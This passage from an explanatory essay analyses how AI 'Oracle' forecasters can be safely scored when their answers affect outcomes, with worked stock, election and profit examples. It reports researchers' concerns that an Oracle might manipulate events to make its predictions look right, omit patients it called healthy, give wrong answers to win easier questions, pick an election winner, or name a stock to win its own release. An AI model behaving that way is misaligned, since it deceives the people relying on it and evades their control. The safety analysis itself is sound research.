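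The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a collection from 2024 has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", and the answer to 30 of them will turn out to be "yes". By late 2026, perhaps 12 of those 30 have resolved. Nearly all the other questions are still open, because nobody can score a "no" until the deadline. If a developer tests a model on the resolved questions, answering "yes" every time will almost always be right, although "yes" is the right answer to only 30% of the whole collection.

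This problem is closely related to verification bias. In the clinic, the Oracle's answer determines whether anyone checks the truth, whereas in the collection of questions, the truth itself determines whether a question can be checked. The developer can avoid the problem by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, whichever way they resolved.

Questions written after the event are harder to fix. Few people would have thought to ask in advance whether a particular bridge would collapse in March, so the existence of the question suggests that the bridge collapsed.

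Even a test free of leaks may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy next year. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a language model doesn't learn from text in strict chronological order. It has to estimate when each text was written, and it is unclear whether a model trained only on text from past times will generalise to future ones. Developers can avoid this problem by asking about events whose outcomes are still unknown, storing the answers and waiting. If they also keep the answers private until the events are over, the scores remain answer-independent, but the test still includes no answer that anyone has acted on.

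### What historical data leave open

In a 2023 Alignment Forum post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein based an objection on that gap. They consider an Oracle that learns from historical data containing no case in which its own prediction affected the outcome. Such data cannot determine what the Oracle will do once its predictions have effects.

They describe three things such an Oracle might have learned to predict. It might predict how the world will actually go, including the effects of its answer. It might predict how the world would go if the Oracle made no prediction. Or it might predict a world in which people consult some Oracle, without recognising that it is that Oracle. All three fit historical data equally well.

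Suppose the Oracle learns from 10,000 old cases in which every patient had a biopsy. It could learn to report whether the patient has cancer, or to report whatever is most likely to match the final record. These two possible Oracles give identical answers on all 10,000 cases, because the record always matched the biopsy. When the clinic starts to take biopsies only after a "yes", the first Oracle answers "yes" for the patient with a 70% chance of cancer and the second answers "no". Alice could not have found out which Oracle she had by testing it on the old cases.

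Hudson and Treutlein identify other differences that would not show up in historical data. An Oracle might try to be as accurate as possible when it answers, or it might try to look accurate in hindsight. The second kind has a motive to make its earlier answers come true. If the clinic later asked it which patients should come back for further tests, it could leave out the ones it had called healthy.

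An Oracle might also care about its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. It would then gain from receiving many easy questions quickly, and it could give a wrong answer about a settled fact to get them. A perfect biopsy policy wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only the reward for the current question.

Even a question about a settled fact can be odd. Suppose Alice asks what an identical Oracle answered to the same question this morning. The earlier answer is fixed, but the Oracle's answer now is strong evidence that the other one said the same. This kind of reasoning worried a commenter on *Oracle paper*. The question is still answer-independent, because S(a | b) includes only what an announcement causes. But an Oracle that chooses answers for what they indicate about other Oracles, which Hudson and Treutlein call "acausal", could treat it differently. They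 add that a smart Oracle of this kind would behave like an ordinary one on the training examples. A question about a tumour doesn't raise this problem, because no Oracle's reasoning helped produce the tumour.

How worrying this is depends on which kind of Oracle training tends to produce. Hudson and Treutlein give one reason for optimism, which is that training might favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Any Oracle has to estimate probabilities, but choosing the highest-scoring report instead of reporting those estimates honestly takes extra calculation that brings no benefit on historical data. However, they also think an Oracle that ignores every effect of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to design training to make it more likely.

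### Training without any signal from the effects of predictions

Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor is one answer to this worry. They require its training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning the training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and the designers' starting probabilities. The effects of a released prediction must not even influence which version of the predictor the designers keep.

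The ban on selection covers a mistake that is easy to make by accident. Suppose the clinic trains five versions of its Oracle on old cases, uses each for a month and keeps the one with the best record. None of the five received a reward for its effects. But if only a "yes" leads to a biopsy, the version that says "no" most often will tend to have the best record, and the clinic will keep it. The rule requires the clinic to choose among versions by their performance on the fixed dataset. The clinic may add the results of real use to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

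The proposal also separates a fact from its record. It labels most text as a communication act, so the clinic's entry would become something like "the clinic recorded on 3 May that this patient was healthy". Whether the patient was healthy is a separate statement with its own probability. Training requires the system to consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. The system should then be able to learn that "healthy" is weak evidence of health from a clinic that examined nobody. Bengio and colleagues' model of the world also includes the choice of what to observe, which in principle lets the system correct for selective biopsies as a statistician would.

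A consequence-invariant predictor can still estimate the effects of releasing a given prediction, because it treats the release as an outside intervention. If several predictions would each come true once released, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

This reply meets part of the objection. In Hudson and Treutlein's setting, many policies fit the historical data equally well. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that measures how far the predictor is from a single target, the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the data. A perfectly trained predictor would match that target on every question, including questions about its own effects, so there would be no tie to break. Real training stops short of perfection, and for that case they offer a bound:

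chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To get R, they group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the most that training can increase this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real system.)

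The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many false predictions that fit together, which is rare among predictors that have not been selected for causing it. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours harm. Both arguments can fail if danger is correlated with something that training does favour. For example, an Oracle that tries to match the final record may follow a simple general rule, so its errors would fit together even if none had been rewarded individually. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden goal of this sort would have to produce a rare pattern of errors, and they assume that training doesn't make such patterns much more common. Hudson and Treutlein's doubt about what arises by default applies to that assumption.

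The safety result also requires the starting probabilities and the dataset to be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to steer events. The system must also learn to apply the distinction between claims and facts in areas where it has seen few confirmed facts, a premise that Bengio and colleagues say needs empirical support. Their design doesn't start from an existing language model, so good results from today's language-model forecasters would be only indirect evidence for it.

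For the patient with the lump, the bound's most important limit is that it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A disinterested predictor could still wrongly clear this patient if its data came from clinics that seldom checked the people they sent home.

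## A question about markets: which stock will rise most?

Unlike whether a patient has cancer, a share price can change because of the Oracle's answer. The price depends on what people believe the share is worth, and a trusted answer changes what they believe. If Alice asks which stock will rise most and the Oracle names one, some people will buy it and push its price up.

Armstrong used this question to introduce an early form of the low-bandwidth Oracle in a forum post, *Confirmed Selective Oracle*. The user gives the Oracle a list of 1,000 stocks, and it names the one it expects to gain most over the coming year. A year later, someone enters that stock's rank among the 1,000, and the Oracle's only goal is to make that number as small as possible. The Oracle is "selective" because it picks from a fixed list, and "confirmed" because the stock's actual performance determines its score, so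 nobody has to define truth for it.

Armstrong noted that the stock the Oracle names must still be the one that does best after people learn the answer, even if the user buys the stock or the answer leaks. He expected this requirement to reduce accuracy somewhat. An Oracle that could identify the best stock if nobody heard its answer might identify only one of the top ten once the user acts on it. He could accept that loss unless the task is "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns disappear because people find them and act on them.

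That remark is about buying that makes a good answer bad. Buying can also make a bad answer good, which is why Armstrong and O'Rorke count this among the worst questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle. How bad the question is depends a good deal on how Alice scores the answer.

### Rewarding the return or the rank

The Oracles paper turns the rank into a reward between 0 and 1. In the version that Armstrong wrote alone, L is a list of companies, |L| is the number of companies on it, and r is the rank of the named company's stock at the end of the year:

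R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

The best stock earns a reward of 1, the worst earns 0, and the steps between them are equal. If Alice cares mainly about finding the very best stock, Armstrong suggests a reward of 1/r, where r is the stock's rank. With 1,000 stocks, dropping from first place to tenth reduces the reward from 1 to 0.991 under the first rule, but to 0.1 under the second.

The two rules can also favour different stocks. Suppose one stock is certain to finish tenth, and another has a 20% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of finishing 500th. The first rule favours the certain tenth place, by 0.99 to 0.60, while the second favours the riskier stock, by 0.20 to 0.10.

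A third option is to reward the Oracle according to the named stock's percentage return instead of using ranks. In an invented example, stock A gains 5%, B gains 4% and C gains 1% if the Oracle stays silent. Naming a stock adds two percentage points to its return and doesn't affect the others.

| | Return in silence | Return if named | Rank reward in silence | Rank reward if named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
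| A | 5% | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4% | 6% | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

If Alice rewards the return, A is the top answer in silence and still the top answer when each stock is scored in the world where the Oracle names it. Every candidate gets the same two points, so the order doesn't change. If she rewards the rank, naming A and naming B both earn the full reward, because a named B gains 6% and overtakes A, which gains only 5% when the Oracle hasn't named it. The single top answer is gone, and the Oracle can choose whose shareholders to enrich. (On the every-world reading the question fails under both rules, since B beats A whenever the Oracle announces B.)

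Hudson and Treutlein describe the same freedom for the whole market, where a highly trusted oracle could cause either a rise or a fall by predicting it.

The problem disappears if naming a stock adds only 0.4 points to its return. The returns when named are then 5.4%, 4.4% and 1.4%. If B is named, it still finishes behind A and earns 0.5, so A stays on top under both rules. A's lead in returns is one point and the shift is 0.4, so this version also passes the lead-and-shift test.

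The tie in the first version depends on the Oracle knowing the returns exactly. Another version keeps only A and B, with the same two-point push, but each return varies independently around its expected value with a standard deviation of 30 points. A then beats B about 53% of the time if the Oracle names A, and B beats A about 51% of the time if it names B. The Oracle should say A, though the difference in expected reward is only about 0.02. If naming B added more than four points and naming A still added two, the Oracle would say B. So when returns are uncertain, the most important factor is whether an announcement pushes some stocks harder than others.

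### How far recommendations move prices

Some of the best evidence comes from television. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, studied *Mad Money*, an American show on which Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends stocks. Their sample was 391 stocks that he first recommended buying between November 2005 and June 2006. The show airs at 6 p.m., after the New York market closes, so they measured the change from each stock's closing price to its opening price the next morning, then subtracted the average change for companies of similar size and valuation.

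The recommended stocks rose by an average of 3.38% overnight, with a rise of 6.69% for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67% for the largest. After-hours trading records show that the jump came within the hour of the broadcast. The crew usually taped the show earlier, and prices did not respond during the taping, so it is hard to argue that Cramer and the market were both reacting to the same news.

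The size of the jump also depended on who was watching. An extra 34,000 high-income households, about one standard deviation, added more than 0.8 points to the average overnight rise, while the number of low-income viewers made no detectable difference. Stocks rose less when Cramer recommended several on the same evening. Alice would need similar facts about her own Oracle's audience to put an upper limit on the shift.

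Engelberg and colleagues found little evidence that Cramer could pick stocks. The average gain peaked at just over 3% two days after the show and was below 2% by the nineteenth trading day. When the recommendation was the only news about the company, the gain shrank from 3.8% to 1.1% over fifty trading days. When there was other news, the gain was 2.0% after one day and 2.7% after fifty. The abstract of the published version of *Market Madness?* reports that the overnight returns reverse over the next few months, and that recommendations to sell affected prices only weakly.

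Prices respond even faster to professional analysts. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market efficiency in real time*, studied two segments on the business channel CNBC that reported analysts' views of individual stocks while the market was open. Prices moved within seconds of the first mention and fully reflected positive reports within one minute. An analyst's view may contain real information about a company, and if it does, there is less reason to expect the price change to reverse.

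Researchers have mostly studied the effect of AI advice on markets by looking at times when the AI was unavailable. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, starting about half an hour after an outage began. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

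*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, trading volume among small private investors fell by 5.6%. Stocks also moved together less, with a single market-wide pattern accounting for about 11% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17% at normal times. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by private investors tended to be followed by further price falls for some minutes and then a rebound over the next few days. He reads that as shared overreaction, with many people getting similar answers and making similar mistakes.

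The two studies differ on whether this does harm. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found signs that ChatGPT made prices more informative overall, while He found that it reduced liquidity and increased volatility. Neither study had data on what investors asked or what ChatGPT replied, so neither can measure the effect of a single recommendation.

For *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) had access to the questions and answers on one platform. The overall tone of the AI's answers about a stock correlated with unusual movements in its price that day. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, warned in an article from CUHK Business School that the AI mostly reflects the mood already in the market, so the correlation may not mean that the answers moved the prices. Wu added that users who trust the answers might still push a price up by acting on them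 together.

An adviser can move prices even when its advice is poor. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity and found recurring problems, including financial misconceptions and invented or outdated information. The models could beat the market, but only with considerable human guidance. Cramer's viewers moved prices because they trusted him, whether or not he deserved it, and the followers of an unreliable AI adviser could do the same if there were enough of them.

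### How the push compares with the gaps between stocks

A push of 3% matters because stocks' *expected* returns are close together. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) sorted stocks into ten groups by a model's predicted returns. In most versions of the model, the top group went on to earn about 1.3% a month and the second group 0.8% or 0.9%. The average overnight push from *Mad Money* equals about seven months of that difference, and even the push on the largest companies equals more than one month of it.

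These are group averages, and single stocks may differ more. In *What Is the Expected Return on a Stock?*, Martin and Wagner (2019) estimated expected returns for individual companies from option prices and concluded that they vary considerably more, over time and across stocks, than earlier work had recognised.

To estimate roughly what such variation would mean for Alice, suppose that expected annual returns follow a bell curve, with an invented gap of ten percentage points between the stocks at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best of 1,000 stocks then leads the second best by only a little over one point on average. To pass the lead-and-shift test on returns, the lead would have to exceed 1.34 points with the push measured for the largest companies, or 6.76 points with the average push.

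Unequal pushes do more damage. In the example of the invented stocks A, B and C, let A and B be very large companies and C a very small one. If each stock gets the push measured for companies of its size, and the push lasts until Alice settles the reward, A returns 5.67% when named, B 4.67% and C 7.69%. An Oracle rewarded on return will recommend C, even though C would return the least of the three if the Oracle said nothing. Armstrong and O'Rorke had this risk in mind, and measured pushes are large enough to cause it when the stocks' returns without a recommendation are this close.

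Those gaps are what a good forecaster can expect from public information. An Oracle that could foresee the actual returns would see much wider gaps. If actual returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, the winner among 1,000 stocks finishes nearly nine points ahead of the runner-up on average, more than twice the average *Mad Money* push. But an Oracle that good would soon have followers with far more money than a television audience.

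### When buying removes the gain

Suppose a stock costs $100 today. The Oracle correctly predicts that it will be worth $130 in a year, and everyone trusts the Oracle. If investors will accept an 8% return, they will bid the price up to about $120 as soon as they hear the prediction.

Whether the answer was right depends on which starting price Alice uses. If she measures from the price before the announcement, the stock gains 30%, just as it would have if the Oracle had stayed silent. The announcement only made most of the gain happen sooner. If she measures from the price after the jump, the stock gains about 8%, and one the Oracle didn't name could easily gain more. In that case naming the best stock is self-defeating, and the Oracle scores higher by naming one whose price will barely react to the announcement.

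Measuring returns from the later start is closer to what most investors experience. Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011), which summarises Busse and Green's study, notes that traders made small profits if they acted within 15 seconds of the first mention. But Engelberg and colleagues calculated that buying Cramer's picks one trading day late and holding them for fifty trading days trailed a standard benchmark by 1.1 percentage points a month when the company had no other news.

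If Alice measures the stock's rise from before the announcement, she may reward the Oracle for a jump that it caused and that she invested too late to profit from. Measuring from after the announcement tracks her profit more closely, but it gives the Oracle a reason to avoid its best answers.

Other traders may reverse an unjustified price rise caused by the Oracle's answer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which every share has a true value that trading cannot change. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices stayed closer to that value, even though the models tended to trade alike. In a market like that, the effect of a mistaken recommendation would fade quickly. But real traders have to guess the true value, and they may use the Oracle's answer to do it. Betting against a popular stock also costs money,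 because traders pay a fee to borrow the shares they sell. That fee rose after Cramer's recommendations, especially for the stocks that had jumped most, which helps explain why their prices took weeks to come down.

### Ways to make the question safer

The simplest fix is for Alice to keep the answer to herself and trade very little. Suppose a $1 million order raises a stock's price by 0.5%, and smaller orders have proportionally smaller effects. A $10,000 order would then raise it by 0.005%, which is negligible compared with a lead of one percentage point. Trading so little also limits her profit from any single answer.

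Secrecy doesn't help much if the people who share the secret trade heavily on it. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, by Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, studied a period when the US securities regulator sent company filings to a small group of investors before releasing them to the public. Those investors' trades brought the new information into prices within minutes, and brought in more of it when the head start was longer. Alice's episode lasts a year, so a valuable answer would have to stay secret for a long time.

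If she tells nobody and doesn't trade at all until the episode ends, the question becomes answer-independent. By then, however, the answer is out of date. (Erasure would avoid that delay for most answers.)

Alice also has to choose precautions that she will actually follow, because a capable Oracle will predict her behaviour instead of relying on her promises. If it expects her to tell her friends about an exciting small company but not about a dull large one, the small company has an advantage.

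Restricting the list to heavily traded stocks limits that advantage. The measured push on the largest companies was a tenth of the push on the smallest. Companies of similar size should also get more similar pushes, which matters most when Alice rewards returns. But the restriction means she can no longer ask about small companies, which fewer analysts follow and about which an Oracle's answers might have been more informative.

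Alice can widen the lead by shortening the list. Among ten stocks drawn at random from the earlier bell curve of expected returns, the best leads the second best by about two points on average, compared with a little over one point among 1,000 stocks. Two points is more than twice 0.67. A list of ten very large companies, scored on return, would therefore typically pass the lead-and-shift test if the Oracle's audience were no more powerful than Cramer's and large companies' expected returns were as spread out as those of other companies. Some lists of ten will still have two near-equal leaders, and Alice can't easily tell which lists those are.

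A short list also reduces a danger that Armstrong raised in his original post. If naming one of the stocks would somehow lead people to release the Oracle, it will name that stock, whatever the company's prospects. A list of ten is less likely to include such a stock than a list of 1,000.

The length of the episode matters too. If Alice asks about next week, an overnight jump of 3% may decide the result, because the jump has little time to fade and few other stocks have time to rise further on their merits. Over a year, an unjustified rise has more time to fade. But if she uses rank as the reward, even a small remaining effect can change the answer when two stocks are close. She does better to use the return as the reward and to record the starting price before she asks.

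## A question about a public vote: who will win the election?

With stocks, a shift of two or three points can change the answer because so many returns are close together. An election usually has only a few serious candidates, and the winner may be well ahead. In that case, announcing the Oracle's answer can change thousands of votes without changing who wins.

Suppose Alice asks the Oracle whether candidate A or candidate B will win next month's election, and publishes the answer. The Oracle earns one point if the candidate it names wins, and nothing otherwise.

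### Bandwagon and underdog effects

A forecast can move some voters toward the candidate they expect to win (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one they expect to lose (an underdog effect). *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* defines both effects by a party's movement in the polls, so a party that is gaining attracts more votes (bandwagon) or a party that is losing attracts sympathy (underdog). The Oracle's answer is only a name, so voters learn who is ahead but not who is gaining.

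Take an invented underdog effect in which naming a candidate moves one point of the vote to the other side:

| Oracle silent | Oracle announces A | Oracle announces B |
|---|---|---|
| A 52, B 48 | A 51, B 49 | A 53, B 47 |
| A 50.4, B 49.6 | A 49.4, B 50.6 | A 51.4, B 48.6 |

In the first election, A wins whatever the Oracle announces. The announcement changes the vote but not the rewards, so A is always the top answer. In the second election, A would win if the Oracle announced nothing, but naming either candidate makes that candidate lose. Both answers therefore score zero, so an Oracle that preferred B could put B in office by naming A, without lowering its score.

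A bandwagon effect of the same size gives the Oracle a similar choice in the close election, because whichever candidate it names will win. With either effect, each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so the winner stays the same if the margin in the silent world is more than twice the number of points that move.

Real forecasts are uncertain, so suppose A's share of the vote has a standard deviation of two points. If the expected result is 52 to 48, A has an 84% chance of winning if the Oracle is silent and a 69% chance if it names A, while B has only a 7% chance if it names B. The Oracle says A and is probably right. If the expected result is 50.4 to 49.6, A's chance falls from 58% to 38% when the Oracle names A, and B's chance is 24% when it names B. The Oracle still says A, so the question passes on the own-world reading, although A will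 probably lose.

Turnout matters too, because supporters of a predicted winner may decide their votes aren't needed. If A leads 52 to 48, A loses only if more than 7.7% of A's supporters stay home while all of B's vote, but if A leads 50.4 to 49.6, 1.6% is enough.

### The argument that some forecast must come true

The close election seems to support the old view that nobody can correctly predict social events in public. Heitzig describes two proofs published in 1954 as replies to Morgenstern and to Popper, who called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect". (Popper's book on the subject came out in 1957, but he had published much of it as articles in the 1940s.) Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sees the proofs as a response to the literature that followed Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies. The economist Herbert Simon,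 who wrote one of the proofs, said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

A forecaster may never finish correcting an election forecast, because voters would react differently to each corrected figure, which would then need correcting again. Morgenstern made a related complaint in 1935 about economic theories that assume perfect foresight. In passages translated in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), he called the assumption "completely nonsensical" and argued that each person would have to know how everyone's actions affect prices and how their own future behaviour would affect everyone else's.

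Simon's proof concerned elections, while Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used the market for a typical commodity. Both proofs show that the corrections can have an end point. In the notation of the 2023 review *Performative Prediction*, R is the response function, which gives the outcome that follows each published prediction. If Alice publishes a vote share x for candidate A, the actual share is R(x), and her forecast comes true if

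x = R(x)

At least one such x exists if R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the published figure changes very slightly.

To see why, consider the difference R(x) − x. At x = 0 it is zero or more, because nobody can get less than 0% of the vote. At x = 100 it is zero or less, because nobody can get more than 100%. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for some x from 0 to 100, and a forecast of that x is exactly right. Simon made the same argument with a drawing of a curve that has to cross a diagonal line. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

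Suppose voters in the close election react gradually to a published share, and A's result is

R(x) = 50.4 − 0.5(x − 50)

If Alice publishes 50.4, A gets 50.2. If she publishes 50.2, A gets 50.3. Publishing 50.3 gives 50.25, and publishing 50.25 gives 50.275. Each correction is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the figures settle at 50 + 0.4/1.5, or about 50.27. If Alice publishes that forecast, it comes true and A wins. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, recommended adding up such reactions as a series, partly to relieve the "vague emotional discomfort" people feel about infinite chains of them.

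Trial and error doesn't always work. If each extra point in the forecast lowers A's vote share by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the correct forecast is 50.16. A forecaster who starts at 50.4 and keeps correcting will get 49.8, then 50.7, then 49.35, moving further from 50.16 each time. The forecaster has to know R and solve the equation directly instead.

Palacio-Vera thinks this requirement is demanding, because R depends on how much people believe the forecast. If voters in the first version react only half as strongly, the right figure is 50.32 instead of 50.27. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that someone could make a correct private prediction, and so could also know how people would react to a public one. They concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction.

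Later work narrowed that conclusion. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. He gives traffic jams as an example of a situation with only hermits, and bank runs as an example of one with only trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The main obstacle is then that people may not believe the forecaster.

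### Why two names can leave no right answer

Critics of the 1954 proofs have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) argued in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem was misplaced. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

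*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives two reasons why elections violate the assumption. First, voters come in whole numbers, so in a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 20% or 30% of the vote but not 25%. Second, people round what they read, so they treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%.

In a large electorate, neither point matters much as long as voters react gradually. With a million voters, the possible shares are only 0.0001 points apart. If Alice rounds 50.27 to 50.3, A gets 50.25 and her forecast is off by 0.05 points. Grunberg and Modigliani also noted that continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a correct prediction, and Harel accepts that such a prediction may exist without continuity.

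A jump in voters' reaction is more serious because it can make every forecast wrong. Suppose voters ignore the exact figure and notice only who is ahead. Any forecast above 50 then leaves A with 49.4, any forecast below 50 gives A 51.4, and a forecast of exactly 50 moves nobody and leaves A with 50.4.

The same thing happens when Alice allows only the two candidates' names as answers. This forces a jump in how voters react, even if they would have reacted smoothly to a number. So the short list that protects her from manipulative messages can also remove the only correct forecast.

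Adding "too close to call" to the list helps only if she defines it carefully, because a careless definition can simply change which elections have no right answer. Suppose that answer changes no votes, and she counts it as right when the margin is two points or less, and a name as right only when that candidate wins by more than two. If the result in the silent world is 51.5 to 48.5, "too close to call" is wrong because the margin is three points. "A" is also wrong, because announcing it cuts the margin to one point.

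She can close the gap by letting the answers overlap. Naming a candidate could count as right whenever that candidate wins, and "too close to call" whenever the margin is four points or less. With the one-point underdog effect, naming A is right if A's share in the silent world is above 51%, and "too close to call" is right if it is between 48% and 52%. Every possible result then has at least one right answer. Where two answers are right, a small bonus for naming a candidate breaks the tie.

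### What makes a prediction self-defeating

Philosophers disagree about which predictions are self-defeating or self-fulfilling. Harel starts with a popular definition from the 1970s, under which a prediction counts if the way its author spreads it helps to make it true or false. He objects that this includes cases where nobody reacts to the prediction's content. For example, a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a group of journals and publishes the prediction in one of them. If the total would otherwise have been one short, publishing the paper makes the prediction true even if nobody believes it.

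Harel prefers a 1963 definition by Roger Buck, which requires people to believe the prediction and act on it, but he finds faults in it too. It covers only people, although other agents could react to predictions. It also depends on whether the prediction is public, even though people may ignore a public prediction for years before they believe it. And it compares what happened with what would have happened if the prediction had stayed private, which nobody can observe.

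By his own definition, a theory is self-defeating if its earlier predictions were true, but people then came to believe its next prediction about the same quantity and their reaction was enough to make it false. A theory is self-fulfilling if its earlier predictions were false, but people's reaction to believing the next one makes it true.

This gives researchers something they can check but doesn't fully avoid the problem. A model that predicted the last election correctly but missed this one may have failed because the economy or the candidates changed. To show that voters' reactions were responsible, a researcher still has to judge what would have happened without those reactions.

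Alice also needs a broader definition than Harel's, because S(a | b) includes every effect of the announcement on the reward, whether or not anyone believes the answer. If news about the Oracle pushes a scandal off the front page, the answer may change the votes of people who never think about the prediction.

Harel divides self-defeating reactions into three kinds, including "weak" and "strong" ones. A weak reaction is predictable, and people aren't trying to prove the forecast wrong, as in the example of A and B. A strong reaction is unpredictable because it is creative. His example is an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth and invents a way to stop it. In an election, a party that hears in June that its candidate will lose may find a new candidate, which could shift the result by far more than one point.

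A "vicious" reaction is a deliberate attempt to make the forecast false. Harel models it as a game in which the forecaster publishes a number and an opponent then chooses the outcome. The opponent can always choose a different number, so no forecast can be right. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted this but thought it unimportant in practice. Harel suggests that firms under price controls may cause shortages to discredit the officials whose forecasts justify the price, though he admits such cases are hard to verify.

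His proof assumes that the opponent can control the outcome, but a small group of voters may control only the exact vote share, not who wins. If 1% of the electorate vote for A but will switch to B to embarrass the Oracle, they can make a published forecast of 52% for A wrong. A still wins with 51%, so in this case it is safer for the Oracle to choose from a short list of names than to give a precise number.

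Harel also argues that self-fulfilling reactions create no special problem for prediction, since they can only help a forecast come true. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants accurate forecasts, but Alice faces the danger that the Oracle could choose the winner of a close election and be right whichever candidate it named.

### How far polls move votes

Most of the evidence on how voters react to forecasts concerns opinion polls. Rochberg summarised a review of early work on polls and on broadcasts of early results, which found no evidence of a large net effect on election results. It couldn't rule out small ones, and there was some evidence for several of them. The net effect can be smaller than the number of voters who change their minds, because some may join the leader while others leave for the underdog. If three voters in a hundred join the leader and two leave, the leader gains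 only one point although five voters have changed their minds.

Experiments since then have given conflicting results. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971) studied contests where voters know little about the issues or the parties, and found that poll results alone didn't make them change their votes. Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind. The effect was stronger among people who often talked to others about how they would vote.

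One experiment from 1996 suggests a much larger effect. In the four days before the first major Republican primary, registered Republicans saw an invented poll with Bob Dole either ahead of Steve Forbes or behind him, and then chose Dole, Forbes or neither. Significantly more participants preferred Dole to Forbes when the poll showed Dole ahead, and the poll explained 6% of the variation in their choices. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of participants chose Dole, the share choosing him would have differed between the groups by roughly 24 percentage points.

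Party loyalty may explain part of the disagreement. Dole and Forbes belonged to the same party, so Republicans could switch between them without abandoning it. Skalaban found a similar pattern in the 1980 presidential election, where favourable polls produced a modest bandwagon effect for Ronald Reagan, which was strongest among voters with the weakest political opinions. But voters in Fleitas's experiment had little party loyalty to stop them switching either, and the polls alone still didn't change their votes.

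Elections in which districts vote on different days offer a natural test of how early results affect later voters. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually gain or lose ground. The answer may depend on the country, on whether voters have seen polls or real votes, and on whether the later vote is a runoff.

None of this measures the effect of an Oracle. People in a survey may react more strongly to a single invented poll than they would to one poll among dozens in a real campaign. But voters have good reason to doubt any single poll, and an Oracle with a good record might influence more of them than a poll does.

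### When the margin is large enough

In 1980 Reagan beat Jimmy Carter by almost ten points in the popular vote. To reverse that result, an announcement would have had to move nearly five voters in every hundred from Reagan to Carter. A modest effect like the one Skalaban found would have been far too small. In 2024 Donald Trump won the popular vote by about one and a half points, so moving fewer than one voter in a hundred would have reversed the result.

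Alice should look at the margin in the places that decide the result, which may not match the national margin. Joe Biden won the popular vote by more than four points in 2020, but his majority in the Electoral College depended on Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, each of which he won by less than one point.

Primaries are especially risky because voters may switch more easily between candidates of the same party and the results can be very close. Dole lost the 1996 New Hampshire primary to Pat Buchanan by about one point.

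Alice doesn't know the margin in advance, but polls give her an estimate. If they put A ten points ahead and could be wrong by up to four, A's margin is at least six points, and an announcement would have to move at least three points of the vote from A to the runner-up to stop A from winning. She can then treat the question as top-answer-preserving, unless something about the Oracle or its audience makes a shift that large plausible. But she needs an Oracle least in these elections, because the polls already point to the winner.

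For a closer election, she can publish a vote share instead of a name. A correct forecast is then possible again, provided that a small change in the published share causes only a small change in the vote. She can also wait to ask until the last polling station has closed. The votes are fixed by then, but if the result is close enough for a recount, officials and lawyers can still react to the answer.

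## A question answered as if nobody would read it: what profit will a company make?

In a close election, every answer on a short list can turn out wrong because people have read it. A counterfactual Oracle avoids that problem by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose Alice asks what profit a company will make next year. If investors and customers trust the Oracle, a high forecast will bring the company investment and orders, and a low one will reduce both. The counterfactual Oracle's forecast leaves out these effects.

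### How erasure works

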